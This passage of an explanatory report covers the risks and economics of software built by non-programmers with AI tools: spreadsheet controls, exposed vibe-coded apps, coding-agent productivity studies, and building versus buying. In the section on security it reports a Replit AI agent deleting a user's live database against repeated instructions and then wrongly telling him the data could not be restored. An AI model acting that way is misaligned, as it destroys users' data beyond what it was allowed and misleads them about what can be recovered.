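Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, instead followed the affected people and their reported contacts. Tracing took six days for the missing cases, compared with three for others. Of the contacts outside their own household reported by people who caught the virus from a missing case, 7.9% became infected, compared with 5.9% in the comparison group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly.

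Findlater and colleagues' method is more direct, because an area's total includes infections unrelated to the error. But their method misses infections among people whom nobody reported as contacts, and deaths were too rare for a small effect to be detectable. Their team also included staff of the agency that replaced PHE. The delay probably caused some extra infections, but how many is uncertain.

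### Spreadsheet controls after Sarbanes-Oxley

Companies have long tried to control homemade programs in finance. After the frauds at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires senior executives to assess whether their company's controls over financial reporting work, and an outside auditor to check that assessment (Panko and Ordway, *Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2008). Most companies used spreadsheets in their financial reporting, so they had to control those too.

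The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published the main guidance on spreadsheets in 2004. It told companies to list every spreadsheet they used for financial reporting, rate the risk of each one, decide what controls it needed, and fix any gaps. The controls included locking formula cells, approving changes and having a second person inspect the logic. *Governance of Spreadsheets through Spreadsheet Change Reviews* (2012) also starts with an inventory, and proposes a backup plan that tracks the versions of each critical spreadsheet.

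Coster and colleagues asked 26 of their companies which controls they had in place:

| Control | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Folders with limited access | 77% |
| Formal review process | 58% |
| Password needed to update a spreadsheet | 58% |
| Independent review group | 23% |
| Policy setting design standards | 12% |
| Compulsory training for developers | 8% |

Limiting access, the most common control, can stop people from overwriting a formula, but it can't catch one that was wrong from the start. Reviewers who know the subject can find such errors, but 7 of 23 companies said their reviewers knew little or nothing about it. Panko and Ordway complain that the PricewaterhouseCoopers guidance gave testing too little weight. When Panko polled finance professionals during a 2005 webcast, only 16% said their company tested nearly all its important financial spreadsheets, and most respondents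 used "testing" to mean just looking the spreadsheet over.

It isn't clear whether the controls reduced errors. The law did make auditors pay attention to spreadsheets. Between 2004 and mid-2008, 77 companies disclosed serious weaknesses in their spreadsheet controls in their annual reports. In Coster's survey, 11 of 24 companies had found people breaking the rules, and 5 had found mistakes in financial statements that came from spreadsheets. Finding a mistake may mean that the controls failed to prevent it or that a review worked. The survey had no comparable figures from before the law, and the companies had volunteered to take part.

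Controls also depend on people following them. At Allfirst, a US subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, a currency trader called John Rusnak hid losses that reached $691 million by 2002. Back-office staff were supposed to calculate each trader's risk independently, but Rusnak persuaded them to use data from his own computer. A supervisor uncovered the fraud after noticing that nobody was confirming Rusnak's trades.

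### Security on the open web

A faulty spreadsheet on an office computer mostly harms the people who use its results, but an app on the web can also expose its data to strangers. In May 2026 the Israeli security company RedAccess described a search for apps that people had made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. These companies let customers host apps on the companies' own domains, so RedAccess could find the apps with ordinary Google and Bing searches, according to a WIRED report that Slashdot quotes.

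RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which also draws on WIRED, reports that more than 5,000 of the apps had essentially no security and close to 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) says all 5,000 contained sensitive corporate information. The lower figure seems more reliable because RedAccess reached it by examining the unprotected apps more closely. Reporters checked some of the examples, including an app that showed which ports a shipping company's vessels were heading for.

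These numbers don't give a failure rate, because many of the 380,000 items were presumably meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu, and a search engine finds only the pages it has indexed. Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* reports that anyone could open over 35,000 apps made with the AI tool Grok Build without logging in, and that many contained customer data. Cyberdine is a Swiss company that sells web hosting and repairs hacked websites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

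*AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) reports that nine in ten of more than 9,000 AI-generated open-source apps had at least one security vulnerability. This figure can't show whether AI-built apps are less secure than professional ones, because almost any large program contains some mistake. At a typical error rate for tested professional code (0.2% of lines), a 1,000-line program has about an 86% chance of containing at least one error, though most such errors have nothing to do with security, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A fair test would compare AI-built and professional versions of the same apps, checking them in the same way and counting the serious flaws. The makers of the open-source apps may also be programmers themselves, so the figure may not apply to software made by non-programmers.

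Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows what can go wrong. Its founder said he hadn't written a single line of its code. The security company Wiz found that anybody could read and change the site's whole database, according to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), a Chinese article on the risks of mass-produced apps. The database held 35,000 e-mail addresses, private messages and 1.5 million access tokens that would have let a stranger post as any agent on the site.

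In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

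The causes were fairly simple. RedAccess's chief executive said the privacy settings made the exposed apps public by default. Moltbook's database lacked working rules about who could see what. A login page doesn't fix that, because a stranger may be able to send requests straight to the database. Lemkin's agent had permission to delete live data, so his instructions were the only protection. The clinic receptionist could make any of these mistakes without seeing anything unusual on her screen.

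### What organisations can do

Some protections don't depend on the maker's knowledge. If the receptionist's app builder gives the agent a separate database of invented patients, the agent can't delete or leak real records while it works. But invented data may lack the oddities of real data, such as appointments with no end time, so she should add some.

Companies that make app builders can also choose safer defaults, such as keeping an app private until its owner publishes it, having the database refuse any request that a rule doesn't allow, and saving backups automatically. Each default protects all of a company's customers, including those who don't know about the risk. But keeping apps private by default won't help if the receptionist makes hers public because a colleague can't open the link, so sharing an app safely has to be easy too.

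Organisations can't review every small tool, so they need some way to choose. Shubbak and Thorne built an Excel add-in that lists an organisation's spreadsheets and scores each one for importance ($I$), complexity ($C$) and use ($U$). With the default weights, the overall score is

$$\frac{15I + 15C + 8U}{38}$$

Suppose a simple spreadsheet used to decide which patients to call first scores 100% for importance, 30% for complexity and 60% for use, which gives it 64% overall. A complicated spreadsheet for the office football league, with 30% for importance and 100% for complexity, also gets 64%. Organisations can change the weights, but it may be better to start with the harm a mistake could do, as Ong and colleagues did when they sorted clinicians' tools into three tiers. Even if PHE's templates were quite simple, they still needed a review.

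Local experts can help with the tools that fall below the threshold. An expert who knows the clinic could check who can open an app, keep a record of the receptionist's requests and the reasons for her rules, and make sure the account belongs to the clinic. Naur thought newcomers could acquire a program's theory only by working closely with people who had it, so a second person should learn how the tool works while the receptionist is still there. A small clinic may not have time for this.

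### The case against heavy control

People often make their own tools because the official route is too slow, as it was at APEX. If a clinic requires a three-week review for a tool that takes 90 minutes to build, the receptionist will probably go back to her paper list or build the tool without telling anyone. The paper list has mistakes too, so blocking the tool isn't necessarily safer.

Written rules may also have little effect. Rittweger and Langan cite a 1992 survey of 107 executives in charge of information systems. About half had rules or guidelines for auditing the programs employees made. They reported full compliance only 10% of the time and said people completely ignored the guidance 41% of the time. The figures cover only programs the executives knew about.

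Hidden tools are harder to protect. If a clinic bans app builders, its receptionist may still build a waiting-list app with a personal account on her own phone. The clinic then can't back up the list, check who can open it, or close the account when she leaves.

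## Does more software mean more benefit, and for whom?

AI has made code much easier to write, but people benefit from a program only if someone finishes it and someone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code ends up in finished programs that people use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of the developers' work and Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot.

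### From code to releases

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with another who had been active on the same date a year earlier and never adopted one. They compared how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks. They took the comparison group from the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

People might also adopt a tool as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. So the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Activity jumped at first with both, but it soon returned to normal for one and settled about 23% higher for the other. With coding agents, the long-run increase in commits (saved changes) was over 100%.

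| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Adding across the rows gives a combined increase from all three kinds of tool of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. "Projects" are those a developer changed in a given week, not new ones. AI tends to write longer code, so some of the increase in lines may not be extra work. But longer code can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

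The figure for releases is the least certain. It counts how many of a developer's recent projects had at least one release that week, regardless of who published it. It also varies by tool, from 29% for users of Claude Code to almost zero for users of OpenAI's Codex.

The study leaves out app builders such as Replit and Lovable because they mainly serve people who aren't developers, so its percentages apply to people who were already writing software.

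### Why so much code adds so few releases

Demirer and colleagues think that human work slows the later stages, because people still have to review the code, combine it with the rest of the program and decide when to release it. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, code and review are needed in fixed proportions, and the higher the elasticity, the more extra code can make up for a shortage of review. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low, so extra code does little to make up for that shortage.

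Take a single stage that combines code with human review and gives the two equal weight. If AI multiplies the amount of code by $A$ and people do the same amount of reviewing as before, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent $-3$ is $(0.25-1)/0.25$, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by no more than about 26%, because the first term is already close to zero.

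The example used equal weights for simplicity, but the weight on code that best fits the data is 0.75, which raises the limit for one stage to about 59%. There are five such stages between a line of code and a release, and each one reduces the gain. All five together limit the increase in releases to about 9%, however much code AI writes. This is close to the 10% observed for autocomplete because Demirer and colleagues chose the weight and the elasticity to fit the autocomplete results.

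The limit holds only while human effort stays the same at every stage. A developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Agents also do some of the later work, and they increased the number of pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues accept that their model is highly simplified, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more stages. The developers in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, so the gap may already have narrowed. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests that companies use smaller teams and move people to the stages where work piles up.

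An agent could write ten versions of the clinic receptionist's waiting-list app in an afternoon, but she would have time to test only one. This bottleneck is similar to the one for pull requests. However, a limit of 26% or 59% doesn't apply to her, because she started with no app.

### More apps, but not more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new software in online stores and measured how much people used it in its first three months. Apple doesn't publish download figures, so they counted ratings for its App Store and downloads for the other stores.

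| Store | New items per month | Share with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 before the surge, about 100,000 by April 2026 | Rose from 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Rose slightly (under 100 downloads) |
| Chrome extensions | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Rose from 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |

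Total use of new apps stayed roughly level on Apple's and Google's stores. Use of new Chrome extensions fell, but it had been falling before coding agents arrived. The number of new iPhone apps roughly doubled, so the average one received about half as many ratings.

More recent figures look similar. TechSpot (2026) reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that Apple's store gained almost 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by only 2%. Part of this surge is a recovery, because the number of new apps per year had fallen by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026). TechSpot attributes the surge to people with little or no coding experience but gives no data on who made the apps.

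One explanation for the lack of users is that many of the new apps aren't very good. Their makers still have to test them, polish them and find out what people want, and AI tools do only some of this work. When an app is so easy to make, people may also publish ideas they would once have dropped.

The other explanation is that good apps are hard to find. *Sorry, new developers, it's vibecodetown* (Six Colors, 2026) describes a writer who receives three to five e-mails a day promoting new apps for Apple devices, and a colleague who gets dozens. A useful app could easily go unnoticed among them, because people don't gain time to try apps as the number of apps grows.

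Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Data on whether people keep these apps after installing them would help. If the problem is discovery, people should keep the new apps about as often as they kept older ones, but if it is quality, they should delete the new ones sooner.

People could also benefit by switching to apps that suit them better, even if they don't use more apps in total. Demirer and colleagues rule this out because the share of apps with almost no audience has grown, but the number of apps that find a small audience can rise even as their share falls. If the number of new iPhone apps rose from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Ratings are also a rough measure of benefit, since many people who like an app never rate it.

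Private tools don't appear in any of these figures. The receptionist's double-booking checker will never be in an app store, and the GitHub data cover only public projects. She is the tool's only intended user, so a small audience wouldn't mean it had failed. Better measures would be whether she still uses it after six months and whether it finds the clashes.

### Building instead of buying

An organisation that needs software can often buy it, so the benefit of building depends partly on what the alternative costs. Malo and colleagues set out the cost of buying over $T$ months as

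$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t + I + A + S$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in month $t$, $I$ is the cost of connecting the product to other systems, $A$ is administration, and $S$ is the cost of being locked in to one supplier. They compare this with the cost of building, which includes checking, hosting, maintenance and failures as well as writing the code. They also allow for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust, which can favour either choice.

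Their example is a department that pays for a screen recorder. Its staff need to capture, trim and share clips, so a replacement can leave out everything else the product does. Malo and colleagues give no figures, so these are invented, for 20 people over two years:

| Buying | Cost | Building | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions at $10 a month each | $4,800 | Writing the tool with an agent | $100 |
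| Connecting it to other systems | $200 | Checking it | $1,200 |
| Administration | $300 | Moving over from the old product | $300 |
| Being locked in | $200 | Hosting at $20 a month | $480 |
| | | Maintenance at $60 a month | $1,440 |
| | | Expected cost of failures | $500 |
| **Total** | **$5,500** | **Total** | **$4,020** |

The department would save $1,480 by building instead of buying. If it had only ten people, it would pay $3,100 to buy, but building would cost almost as much as before. Small organisations may therefore have less reason to replace a product, because a vendor can spread the cost of checking and maintenance over thousands of customers. If better agents halved the cost of checking and maintenance, the department would save another $1,320.

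The department might even gain without building anything, and that gain wouldn't appear in any count of new software. If the vendor cut its price to $6 to keep the customer, buying would cost $3,580, less than building. Malo and colleagues think such pressure on prices could come before vendors lose many sales.

Larger products are harder to replace. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate 12 applications, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. Its developers and their AI agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. But the typical application is only 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own plans.

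### Are organisations buying less software?

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of those whose organisations regularly used AI, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents could make what it needed. The share ranged from 41% in technology to 17% in the public and social sector. It was 39% among healthcare providers and insurers, but only 47 people in that group answered.

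National figures show no shift from purchased software to software that firms make for themselves. Malo and colleagues found that purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms made for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Most of the rest is custom software from outside suppliers.

These findings can both be true. A company that cancels one small subscription but spends more on other software would count towards the 32% and also add to investment in purchased software. The survey is more recent than the investment data, and it didn't measure how much money organisations saved or whether the tools they built worked.

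The national accounts also value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same developers build twice as much with AI, the measured value stays the same. A tool that a receptionist makes in a spare 90 minutes probably won't count at all.

Many in-house tools may not replace a purchase. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about 13,000 respondents described what they build for their organisations. Malo and colleagues report that 77% make small scripts and 63% make internal tools for their team, but only 19% said they were replacing paid vendors. Most respondents were developers, and non-programmers such as receptionists or accountants might answer differently. But non-programmers probably have even more small jobs that no product does.

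### Domain experts and their employers

People with small, unusual needs seem likely to gain the most compared with what they had before. A company that spends $50,000 developing a product needs 500 customers at $100 each to break even. It would struggle to find 500 clinics with the same rules for vaccination sessions, shared rooms and urgent referrals. If an agent can build the tool for $50, one clinic's need is enough to justify building it.

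Each of these gains may be small. The eye clinicians' date calculator saves about 30 seconds per patient. If a thousand clinicians each made something equally useful, the total could be large, but it wouldn't appear in app stores or software sales. Building and checking the tools would take up some of the time saved, and some people would soon abandon the tools they built.

The employer may benefit more than the person who made the tool. If the receptionist saves ten minutes a week, her pay stays the same, and the clinic can give her something else to do. She may prefer the new work to searching for double bookings. She may also become the person who fixes everyone's tools, as local spreadsheet experts often did, without a change in title or salary.

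In the McKinsey survey, which covered all uses of AI at work and not only making software, 80% of people who used AI said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. Perhaps people overestimate their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or perhaps the time they save is too scattered to affect profits. Middle managers and other staff were more likely than executives and senior managers to report at least one negative effect, such as pressure to take on more work (47% compared with 31%).

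Richer Americans are much more likely to have used AI for coding, so many of the early gains probably go to people who were already well off.

Businesses may also differ in how much they gain from the same tool. In 2023, before coding agents existed, Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2025) reports that businesses already doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with the adviser, while weaker ones did about 8% worse.

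The Kenyan owners got business advice from a model that is now very old, so their results can't predict who will gain from coding agents. But owners of stronger businesses may have been better at judging which advice to follow, and that possible explanation is still relevant because people who know their work well are also better at judging which tool to build. People can test software before they rely on it, whereas testing advice to cut prices may mean losing money first.

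Other research doesn't show a consistent pattern. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that AI mostly helps less experienced workers with simple tasks, while the results for complex tasks were mixed. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks, which may make AI look more equalising than it is in ordinary work.

### Founders and AI companies

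AI helps founders by letting them try out an idea before they raise money or hire a developer, but it helps their competitors in the same way. If a founder's advantage was being able to build a booking app at all, that advantage has mostly gone. Advantages that are harder to copy, such as existing customers, exclusive data or a reputation for reliability, should become more valuable.

The app-store figures suggest that it is harder for the typical new app to find users than it was in 2024. They don't show what founders earn, and an average can hide a few large successes. A founder could also make a good living selling software to 30 dentists without listing it in an app store. TechSpot reports that copies of established apps are becoming more common, so success may not last as long as it used to.

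Companies that sell app builders and AI models face less risk, because they get paid even if the app finds no users. Some customers have begun to notice the cost. EY (2026), another consultancy, surveyed at least 500 senior decision-makers in the United States and found that most were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs (the charges for the text that models read and write). In the McKinsey survey, about 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

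Competition between AI companies passes much of the benefit on to customers. Malo and colleagues found that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the tasks in one coding benchmark fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 in August 2025. AI companies can keep more of the gain if customers find it hard to leave. Somebody who can't read code may struggle to move an app to another service, even if the current one doubles its price.

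### Programmers and open-source maintainers

If human review limits how much software gets finished, more code should increase the demand for people who can review it. That would help experienced programmers, at least until agents can review code as well. Professionals may also find work repairing tools that non-programmers have built and come to depend on.

Programmers who take on small, well-defined jobs seem more exposed to losing work, because those are the jobs customers can now most easily do themselves. Malo and colleagues report that Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, had 22% fewer active buyers in its latest results than a year earlier. At its rival Upwork, active clients fell by 4%. Both sites offer many services besides programming, so these figures don't measure how many customers built their own software.

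Programming jobs show little sign of collapse so far. US software publishers employed about 653,000 people in August 2026, close to the peak of 664,000 in November 2022. Job advertisements for software developers are far below their early 2022 level, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released, and they have risen 16% since January 2025. Beginners may be faring worse than these totals suggest. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research in which US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior employees by 13%, although the effects in Denmark were under 1%.

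Volunteers who maintain open-source software could lose out even if everyone else gains. AI agents build on free libraries, but people who never see the code may not know which libraries their app uses, and are then unlikely to report a bug, help fix it or donate. Malo and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which this loss of feedback and support leaves maintainers worse off. Maintainers of popular projects already had more code to review and less time to write their own after Copilot arrived.

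New projects may not make up for the loss. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, projects started before ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors, compared with a median of four for newer ones. Older projects have had more time to attract people, so the gap may shrink. But if one person can build a whole application with an agent, they have less reason to look for collaborators.

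Programmers are also sharing fewer answers in public. Stack Overflow received about 113,000 questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI isn't the only cause. Someone who asks an agent usually gets help faster, but the next person with the same problem can't find the answer by searching.
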